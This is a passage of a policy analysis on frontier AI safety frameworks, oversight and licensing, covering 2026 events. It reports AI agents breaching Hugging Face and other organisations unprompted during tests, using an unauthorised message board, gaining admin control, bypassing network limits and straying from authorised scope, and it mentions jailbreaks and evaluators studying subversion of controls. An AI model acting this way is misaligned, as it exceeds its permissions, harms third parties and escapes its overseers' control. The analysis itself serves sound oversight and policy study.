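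Unlike in the two-developer example, the argument here can hold even for a company that gains nothing by going ahead. Suppose five developers have similar models, and attackers need only one unprotected model to raise the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 0 to 5 percent (the figures are invented). If four developers have no safeguards, the chance is 5 percent whether or not the fifth adds them. Every developer can truthfully say the same, yet together they are responsible for the whole 5 percent. Anthropic calls this kind of comparison "marginal risk analysis", and version 3.0 requires it to publish the comparison when it relies on one.

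The example understates how much safeguards at the company with the best model would reduce the risk, because attackers would prefer that model. It also suggests that the remedy has to cover all five. Anthropic agrees, and its position is close to the case for licensing. It writes that third parties governing every relevant frontier developer would likely be the best way to implement its recommendations, and that these third parties should decide which safety arguments are adequate.

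Besides competition, Anthropic dropped the pledge because the thresholds were much harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but those results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Governments had also not stepped in as Anthropic had hoped.

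Williams and Freund accept that the collective problem is real and, on balance, came to view the update fairly positively. They already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep. But they think dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Releasing a model in breach of a public pledge invites scrutiny and perhaps regulation, while they expect a Risk Report admitting to high risk to cause much less alarm. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own pledges without adding transparency. They add that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for it.

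Anthropic has since changed its position on that last point. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a law that would limit the pace of development as well as block unsafe models, though he still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He defends the company's strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which good practices spread because recruits and customers reward them. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry, replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's "top" is still woefully inadequate, so rivals that copy it may be racing towards dangerous systems with poor protections.

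A more specific criticism concerns the timing. Under the old policy, once a model could do the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, the company had to make a formal case that it had dealt with the risks of misaligned models. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold but that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced that threshold with a much higher one, doubling the pace of AI progress.

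Anthropic had loosened its safety rules before this change. In 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. Each change has a sensible defence. Companies learn that a rule is badly written when they try to apply it, and before this change Anthropic had already begun publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its models. But Anthropic had to meet the standards and also decided whether its own reasons for changing them were good enough.

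### OpenAI's shorter tests and the clauses about rivals

A company can also loosen a framework in practice without rewriting it. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, compared with several months for earlier models, including six for GPT-4. One GPT-4 tester told the paper that some dangerous capabilities came to light only after two months. The paper's sources blamed competitive pressure for the shorter tests. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation, and was confident in its methods.

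The report relied largely on unnamed sources, and shorter testing is not always worse. A computer can run thousands of test questions overnight, but experts need time to discover that a model can help with a task nobody had thought to test. If testing ends before they find that capability, a safety threshold offers no protection against it.

Days after that report, OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework, which said that OpenAI might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 similarly recommended some safeguards for the whole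 industry and warned that Google's adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. So two of Anthropic's main rivals had made some of their safeguards conditional about a year before version 3.0.

These clauses could lead companies to weaken their safeguards in turn. If one company releases a model with weak safeguards, a second may lower its own to a slightly better level, and a third may then cite both. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the rival slows this process but does not stop it, because the reference point is still whatever the least careful developer has done. The clauses are also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, in which the companies promised not to deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. The companies might answer that the commitments let them define intolerable risk for themselves, including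 by comparison with rivals. That is a fair reading of the text, but it greatly weakens the promise.

### Releases that the frameworks changed

The frameworks have mattered in at least one case. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its evaluators had found that the model might help novices build bioweapons. According to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, it was the first model to trigger the company's ASL-3 protections. Anthropic had not established that the model was over the threshold but applied the safeguards as a precaution, and it says it developed better filters for them because of the policy. This is the company's own account of its motives, although one of its critics confirms the basic facts.

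OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025. It had no definitive evidence that its ChatGPT agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the agent as having "High" capability under its framework and turned on the matching safeguards. That month it also postponed the release of an open-weight model to run more safety tests. Its researchers trained a version to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, and judged that it stayed below the High threshold. OpenAI released the model in August.

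In these cases the frameworks, or the tests attached to them, changed how a company released a model and perhaps when, but none stopped a release permanently. The safeguards were also manageable, as Anthropic says of ASL-3, so we cannot infer from these cases what a company would do if compliance meant falling behind its competitors. A company can still pause after dropping a pledge to do so. In November 2026 Anthropic held back the general release of new models and delayed training its next one by six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, although no published rule required it to.

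Softer goals have had some effect as well. Anthropic's Roadmap set a goal of having, by January 2027, an internal method of finding ways around its chemical and biological filters that did at least as well as all the participants in its bounty programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met the goal in October 2026. Anthropic set the goal, chose the comparison and assessed the result itself, but the work would be useful even if a stricter assessor had rated it lower.

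A licensing regulator might not have held Anthropic to its original rule. Anthropic cites a RAND report which finds that the highest security level on RAND's scale, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, is "currently not possible". A regulator that had made this level a condition of release would have had to refuse every developer or relax the condition. Supporters of licensing can reply that a regulator would relax it for all developers at once and might have to defend the change in public, with no product of its own waiting for release. The regulator would still hear the argument Kaplan gave to TIME about competitors blazing ahead, applied to foreign developers.

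## Breaches by AI agents in 2026 and what the companies did

Safety frameworks mostly deal with dangers that a company expects and has written down, but in the summer of 2026 frontier developers had to respond to breaches that were already happening. AI agents, models that work through long tasks on their own using software tools, broke into outside organisations' computer systems while their developers were testing them, although nobody had asked them to. In the best-documented case, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

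### What OpenAI noticed before the breach

The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the agents downloaded four private code repositories and obtained credentials for internal systems. An experimental model that OpenAI used only for research did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model running with reduced safeguards, was also involved.

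OpenAI had several chances to step in earlier, and its own account supplies the dates.

| Date | What OpenAI saw | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled July's alert did not know about the message board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and responders traced it to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
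| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service | Took the service offline, tightened controls and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | Another alert pointed to the same kind of test | Investigated and began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Evidence linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach | Told Hugging Face that day and the public the next |
| 25 July | The investigation was continuing | Stopped all training and use of the research model |

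The June decision is easier to defend than it looks, because responders would have expected some signs of hacking during a hacking test. But by 5 July the agents had taken over one of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI restarted the tests two days later, and the breach began four days after that. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

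Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. It found the connection on 20 July, nine days after the breach began, and then disclosed it quickly. That counts in its favour, although Hugging Face's investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server, so OpenAI might not have been able to keep its involvement secret for long. OpenAI also published the June decision, which outsiders would have had trouble discovering.

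A licence required only before release would not have covered the research model, because OpenAI never intended to release it. Monitoring only customers' use would also have missed the breach. OpenAI says the guardrails in its products would have flagged the agents' conduct as unsafe, but it had left them off to measure what the models could do. To prevent a repeat, a regulator would need authority over internal testing, a much more intrusive power than approving products.

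### Breaches that came to light later

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. The incidents dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). OpenAI's disclosure may have prompted Anthropic to search its own records, which is how defenders of self-regulation hope publicity will work. Even so, the earliest breach had gone undisclosed for at least three months.

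The delay was similar in Australia. An AI agent accessed the country's Medicare portal in June, and the government received the report in September. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists the hacking of an Australian government website among a wave of admissions that followed the Hugging Face breach. A government has far more power to demand answers than a private company does, but it can use that power only on incidents it knows about. If the victim doesn't notice the intrusion, the government finds out only if the developer chooses to report it.

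METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had documented dozens of such incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation.

Hugging Face could ask OpenAI for information, but it had no regulatory power to inspect the company. A state attorney general can get further by suing, because a court can order a company to produce documents. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, about four months after the Hugging Face breach. ITPro reports that he described the breach as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". OpenAI can contest these allegations. A lawsuit may establish who was at fault, but it is a slow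 way to find out whether a test running today is safe.

### What the outside reviewers could see

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to examine the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three people worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They received about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and reasoned, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

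The reviewers took no payment, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. OpenAI originally planned for two days on site and invited them back twice when they needed more data. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report except the general scope and terms of the review. METR says the report notes every redaction that was important to its conclusions.

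The review's scope was a bigger limitation. OpenAI restricted it to 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records the reviewers read were from 7 July or later. According to Greenblatt (2026), one of the three reviewers, the agreement also excluded other subjects, including how well the safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. The reviewers could therefore describe the agents' conduct in detail but could not examine OpenAI's. OpenAI is the only source of information about the decision not to stop the test on 27 June.

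METR depends on good relations with the companies, and it knew that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders next time. It says these considerations affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its substantive claims. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* argues that nobody should call such a review independent, because OpenAI could refuse access after the next incident. The commenter would prefer access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates plane crashes. This criticism of the arrangement seems right, but it is no reason to reject the findings. METR published embarrassing facts about OpenAI's models, and without the review the public would have had only OpenAI's version.

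### The pauses

In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" and said it had locked away the research model and delayed its frontier training runs. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which models learn from rewards) for models it meant to deploy. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

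In September, after an agent got around a network restriction during training, OpenAI stopped the affected run and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations in August and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

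These decisions suggest that competition does not always prevent a company from stopping. The shelved release is the strongest example, because the reported reason was a poor result in OpenAI's own tests rather than damage to a customer. The September pause also covered much more than the training run in which the agent had misbehaved.

These cases are weaker evidence that a company will stop when it should. OpenAI received an alert in June and let the test continue. It halted training in July, after Hugging Face had made the breach public and OpenAI had traced it to its own agents. OpenAI may have acted because of the publicity or because it had learned how serious the problem was. Both happened within a few days, so we cannot tell from the dates which mattered more. The later pauses do not resolve the question either, because the whole industry was under scrutiny by then.

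The companies also decided for themselves when to resume training. In September, OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). By mid-November, OpenAI was arranging for METR to study its largest reinforcement learning run, which suggests that large-scale training had resumed or soon would. Anthropic likewise decided how long its November training delay would last.

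A company can also stop some activities while speeding up overall. METR concluded in November that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Part of METR's assessment overlapped with Amodei's public call for the industry to slow down. We therefore cannot infer the pace of a company's research from its announced pauses, though speeding up while calling for a slowdown need not be hypocrisy, as the two-developer example showed.

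An outside authority would not necessarily have done better on 27 June either, because it would have had no staff present, while OpenAI's on-call staff could act within hours. But it could have required in advance that such an alert stop the test until someone outside the team approved a restart, so that the people who wanted the results did not make the decision alone.

### Embedded evaluators since September

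In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for a slowdown. He proposed embedding outside evaluators in the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to embedding evaluators without waiting for its rivals. Altman matched this commitment, promising evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems.

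In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team the access it had promised, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the six team members received company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on risk, except about customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

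Other evaluators have weaker rights than METR. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's approval before publishing. These limits matter for any proposal to make biological safeguards a condition of release. Anthropic compares its system to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is fair for daily access, but METR is there at Anthropic's invitation and lacks the legal mandate and regulator's backing that bank examiners have.

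OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with four organisations:

- **Apollo Research** will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that it may publicly explain the limits of its work.
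- **Transluce** will review the company's internal alignment tests on site for six weeks, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- **METR** will carry out two assessments, one of alignment and one of monitoring.
- **Goodfire** will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings.

This is less than Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messaging. If an employee contacts Apollo's team without prior approval, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That would discourage employees from reporting managers who ignored a warning.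 OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

OpenAI also fired three employees who had worked on safety, including Tomek Korbak, its technical contact for the outside reviewers of the Hugging Face breach. The firings alone do not show retaliation. Korbak has since called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

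In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to do it, but agrees that it falls short of the pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention what Altman had said in September. The accord is less demanding than the pledge, so a company that measures itself against it can report success while falling short of the pledge.

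Even a company that gives an evaluator generous access may restrict what the evaluator can publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. This review began before the embedded programme and was separate from it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing what drives the acceleration could show others how to go faster. He may well be right, but readers must then trust METR's judgement, and METR cannot order Anthropic to act on what it saw. A government examiner could read the same evidence, keep it secret and act on it, provided the government had people capable of understanding it.

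## Voluntary government testing and the suspension of Claude Fable 5

US government examiners normally see a frontier model before release only if its developer agrees. By May 2026, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had voluntary testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI calls itself the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. Hatheway contrasts this role with that of an independent evaluator. In June, the White House ordered a second voluntary scheme. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a different power to force Anthropic's newest models offline.

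### The order of 2 June

President Trump had planned to sign an AI order on 21 May but postponed the signing that day, while company executives were travelling to the ceremony. Fortune (2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had lobbied against the draft, which would have created a government testing regime for advanced models.

On 2 June, the president signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Under it, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified assessment of their cyber capabilities. Officials had 60 days to design a voluntary framework for these models. A developer could ask whether its model qualified, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners",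 and help choose those partners.

The order expressly provides that nothing in its section on frontier models lets officials make developers get a licence or other government approval before they build, publish or release a model. But this limits only how officials may read that section. A later clause preserves every power that agencies already hold by law, including the Commerce Department's power over exports.

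Even with full cooperation, the scheme leaves gaps. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer only two, and the order does not require anyone to delay a release if the tests go badly. The order also defines the category by cyber capabilities alone, so it would exclude a model that could help design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking. The licence discussed here, by contrast, would depend on biological safeguards.

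### Eighteen days offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable has extra guardrails for public use. Anthropic offered Mythos only to selected users. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the American government and Britain's AI Security Institute both helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch.

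At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a government licence before letting any foreign national, including its own employees, use either model inside or outside the United States. Gizmodo reports that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

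According to Anthropic, the letter gave no specific security concern. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents the government's reasons, which Sacks made public, alongside Anthropic's response. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had shown officials a way around Fable's guardrails, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Anthropic answered that the method was narrow and exposed only minor, already known flaws, which other public models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also find.

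Outsiders could not tell who was right, because the government did not publish its evidence and Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, adds that the warning went to officials who had taken no part in the earlier evaluations. The government therefore stopped Fable through a different channel from the one it had used to test it.

Talks between Anthropic's executives and Lutnick ended the suspension in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos to a group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day, after about 18 days. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Lutnick said in his letter that Anthropic had pledged to address security risks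 and to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. According to 9to5Mac, Anthropic also promised to report malicious activity.

Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic also said it would give federal authorities its frontier models before release and assign research staff to the collaboration. The June order had presented this early access as voluntary, but Anthropic promised it after a compulsory shutdown. Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The administration didn't explain what had changed to make the model safe enough.

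### An export control on answering questions

Lutnick used what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter. It lets Commerce privately tell one company that it needs a licence, effective immediately, without the usual steps of proposing a rule, inviting comments and publishing a final version. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce has often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

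To apply export controls to foreigners inside the United States, Commerce also had to treat the use of a model as a release of its technology. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is a stretch. A customer sends a prompt and receives an answer but never sees the weights or code, and Commerce itself explained in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology is not a release. Lutnick's letter also covered foreigners of every nationality, while the regulation he cited concerns military-intelligence users from specified countries. Commerce could reply that access gradually gives away the technology because rivals can train their own models on a large number of Claude's answers, a danger Anthropic itself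 has warned about.

Rozenshtein finds the government's authority plausible, partly because some answers might count as controlled information if they helped someone build a cyberweapon. But he points out that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if existing law clearly covered such access. The company Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

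### Licensing without published rules

On 26 June, while Fable was still suspended, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It launched the model broadly only after the administration gave its approval in July. Altman did not object to extensive safety testing, but he said he disliked "the government picking the customers", as quoted in CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

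*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, says the administration had reportedly finished the voluntary framework by early August but declined to publish it. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, takes much the same view of the June order, calling it an involuntary preapproval regime in practice.

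The suspension of Claude Fable 5 changes the argument over licensing because the state has already used the power to stop a model, which opponents of licensing often warn against giving it. A licensing statute could add published conditions, a duty to apply them to everyone, and a way to appeal.

The Fable dispute shows how much the conditions matter. If a published rule had barred the sale of any model whose safeguards someone knew how to bypass, Anthropic suspects that no developer could yet have complied. It says that applying such a standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. If the rule had instead barred a model only when a bypass gave users dangerous abilities they could not get from other public models, the case would have depended on whether GPT-5.5 could do the same things, which a competent laboratory could check. Under this second rule, as under the clauses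 about rivals in the companies' safety frameworks, the least careful developer would set the level. But under either rule, Anthropic would have known what it had to fix, and OpenAI would have faced the same test.

The government's conduct is hardest to defend on equal treatment. It reportedly had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable cyber capabilities. According to Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Britain's institute had even found a universal jailbreak (a method that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of request) in GPT-5.5 before its launch. Anthropic says nobody had found one in Fable. OpenAI may have repaired the flaw before release, and Fable may have been the more dangerous model once jailbroken. A regulator bound to equal treatment would have had to state such reasons for treating the models differently.

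Anthropic complied with the directive, but it wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its proposed law includes safeguards against agency overreach, though the company has an interest in how strict they are.

### A regulator the president can fire

The same events are the best argument against a licence. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon had designated the company a "supply-chain risk". A federal court blocked the Pentagon's measures (Wilf-Townsend 2026, *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*). When the export directive arrived in June, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it as proof that he had been right to throw Anthropic out.

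None of this proves that Lutnick acted out of spite. The government also held back OpenAI's model, though by request rather than by order, and the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But outsiders could not tell a security decision from a political one, and a president could exploit that uncertainty to punish a company or reward one. The Center imagines an administration secretly naming the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" before an election and refusing the Democratic National Committee the same status. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) sees a particular danger of retaliation with AI because people use it to produce speech.

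Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argues that the problem is now built into any federal agency. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided in June 2026, the Supreme Court held that the president may dismiss a federal trade commissioner over policy, despite a statute limiting such removals. Gadinis concludes that every agency except the Federal Reserve now answers to the White House. He applies this to several proposals in which the president can fire whoever makes the final decision, including Senator John Thune's proposed office with power to block releases and the Treasury's plan for an industry body that reports to one of its officials.

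One reply is to fix the licensing criteria in the statute. If a developer must show only that it monitors use and has working biological safeguards, an official who refuses a licence over a Pentagon contract has to invent a reason that outsiders can test. This works better against punishment than against favouritism, because a company that gets a licence too easily will not complain, and the public may never learn what the examiners found. The criteria also leave room for judgement, because somebody must decide how well a safeguard has to work.

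Courts can then check the reasons. They restrained the Pentagon, and the Center for American Progress wants judicial review and mandatory disclosure whenever an administration restricts a model, whatever legal power it uses, with a possible override by Congress. But a lawsuit can easily take more than eighteen days, which is already a long time for a company to have its newest product offline. Judges also tend to defer to the executive on national security. Anthropic sued the Pentagon but negotiated with Commerce, perhaps because bargaining was faster. It was also preparing to go public, which would have made a long fight with Washington especially costly.

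Before *Slaughter*, the obvious reply was an independent commission whose members the president could not remove at will. Gadinis would instead have a private board write the standards and auditors check compliance, as in accounting. But his own account of accounting's history weakens the claim that such a board would be independent. The international accounting board was a professional club for decades, and it changed only after the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) refused to recognise its rules. On Gadinis's reading of *Slaughter*, the SEC now answers to the president too.

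Wilf-Townsend claims less for private bodies. He thinks outside auditors would be a partial buffer because a president could not fire them, but he would keep a federal agency above them. Transformer's *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one* proposes insulating fact-finding from politics and leaving political decisions to politicians. That would have helped with Fable. If an outside laboratory had published its comparison of Fable with GPT-5.5, Lutnick could still have suspended Fable, but he would have had to explain why he was treating the two models differently.

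The objection that licensing would allow political control therefore counts at least as much against the present arrangement. A badly drafted licensing law could still make things worse. Today the government has to act, and find a legal basis, to stop a model. Under a licensing system, officials could stop one by not deciding on its application. A statute would have to set a deadline for decisions and restrict the use of export controls to stop models. Otherwise a president could use both licensing and export controls to pressure a company.

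### Testing by consent in Britain and America

Britain has relied on developers' consent for longer, but in September 2026 Anthropic did not give the AI Security Institute access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to a Financial Times report relayed in TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The institute had tested Anthropic's earlier models before release. Anthropic gave no reason, and British officials reportedly feared that American companies were turning protectionist. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release only the week before, as quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

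Anthropic's motive may have been caution about Washington, since the June directive would have barred British testers from using Fable, but this is a guess. Whatever the motive, the timing is awkward for Anthropic. Amodei published his call for embedded evaluators two days after *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) described the concern inside the British government. Anthropic had promised early access to the American government, which had just shown that it could shut down the company's models, whereas Britain's institute had no comparable power over the company.

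The British institute has had more generous funding than its American counterpart, CAISI. It grew out of a taskforce that received an initial £100 million from the government in 2023, though that was start-up money rather than an annual budget. Published figures for CAISI range from about $10 million a year (Kornbluh) to $15 million (Sexton, citing the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank). The figures may measure different things, such as the money Congress set aside for the centre and the money it actually spends.

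A lack of staff constrains CAISI as much as a lack of money. Sexton reports agreement across the political spectrum that it has too few people, and Wilf-Townsend notes that government agencies must recruit scarce specialists on civil service pay. Sexton wants Congress to give CAISI at least $100 million a year, nearly seven times the higher estimate of its budget. The funding would apply whether CAISI vets models itself or oversees private auditors who vet them.

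## A licence before release: the 2024 Senate framework and its successors

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, brought the idea of licensing frontier models to Congress. On 16 May 2023, he proposed to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee an agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and withdraw the licence from developers that broke its safety standards. In July, Markus Anderljung and more than twenty co-authors, several of them employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and that capabilities spread quickly. They considered self-regulation only a first step. Governments would also need safety standards, information about what developers were doing, and a means of enforcement, such as licensing.

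### What the senators proposed

In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published the *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks*, a short proposal rather than a bill. It would cover a model only if the developer used more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP) to train it and the model was either broadly capable or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. A chip of the kind developers used in 2024 does roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so 10²⁶ operations would take about 29,000 such chips 100 days.

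A model needs a licence only if it meets both conditions, so a specialised biology model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would not need one, even if it were better at designing pathogens than any chatbot. President Biden's 2023 executive order, from which the senators took the 10²⁶ figure, set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The senators left out this lower threshold, although biological weapons are one of the four extreme risks they name, along with chemical, cyber and nuclear threats.

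Companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing power would report big purchases and check who their customers are, especially foreign ones. A developer would notify the oversight body before it started training a covered model. During development, it would build in safeguards against the four risks and protect the model from theft and leaks. The body could require reports on both. Before release, the developer would submit the model for evaluation and obtain a licence.

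So a developer would need permission to release a model, but would only have to give notice before training it. If OpenAI's research model was large enough, the security standards would have applied to it before its agents breached Hugging Face in 2026, but the licence requirement would not have applied because the model was unreleased.

The licence would come in tiers. A low-risk model could be licensed for open-weight release, while a riskier one might be licensed only for vetted customers, or for public use with restrictions. Anthropic made a similar distinction when it offered Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 to selected users, but under the framework the oversight body would decide. Tiers also give examiners an alternative to refusing a licence, which should make them more willing to act on doubts about a model.

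Examiners could consider only the safeguards against the four risks, so they could not refuse a licence on the grounds that a model was politically biased or that its developer had been in a dispute with the Pentagon. The senators did not define "sufficient" safeguards, and they set no deadline for decisions, no penalties and no right of appeal. They also did not require a developer to monitor use after release, unless the examiners treated monitoring as one of the safeguards.

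They also left Congress to choose the oversight body from four options:

- **An interagency committee** modelled on the one that reviews foreign investments for security risks. It could borrow experts from several departments, but they would have to agree.
- **The Commerce Department**, using its standards institute and its export control bureau. CAISI belongs to the institute, so this option would join the testers to the officials who can stop a model, who acted separately in the Fable dispute.
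- **The Energy Department**, which oversees the national laboratories and already handles nuclear secrets and very large computers.
- **A new agency**, which would have no competing duties but would have to recruit everyone from scratch.

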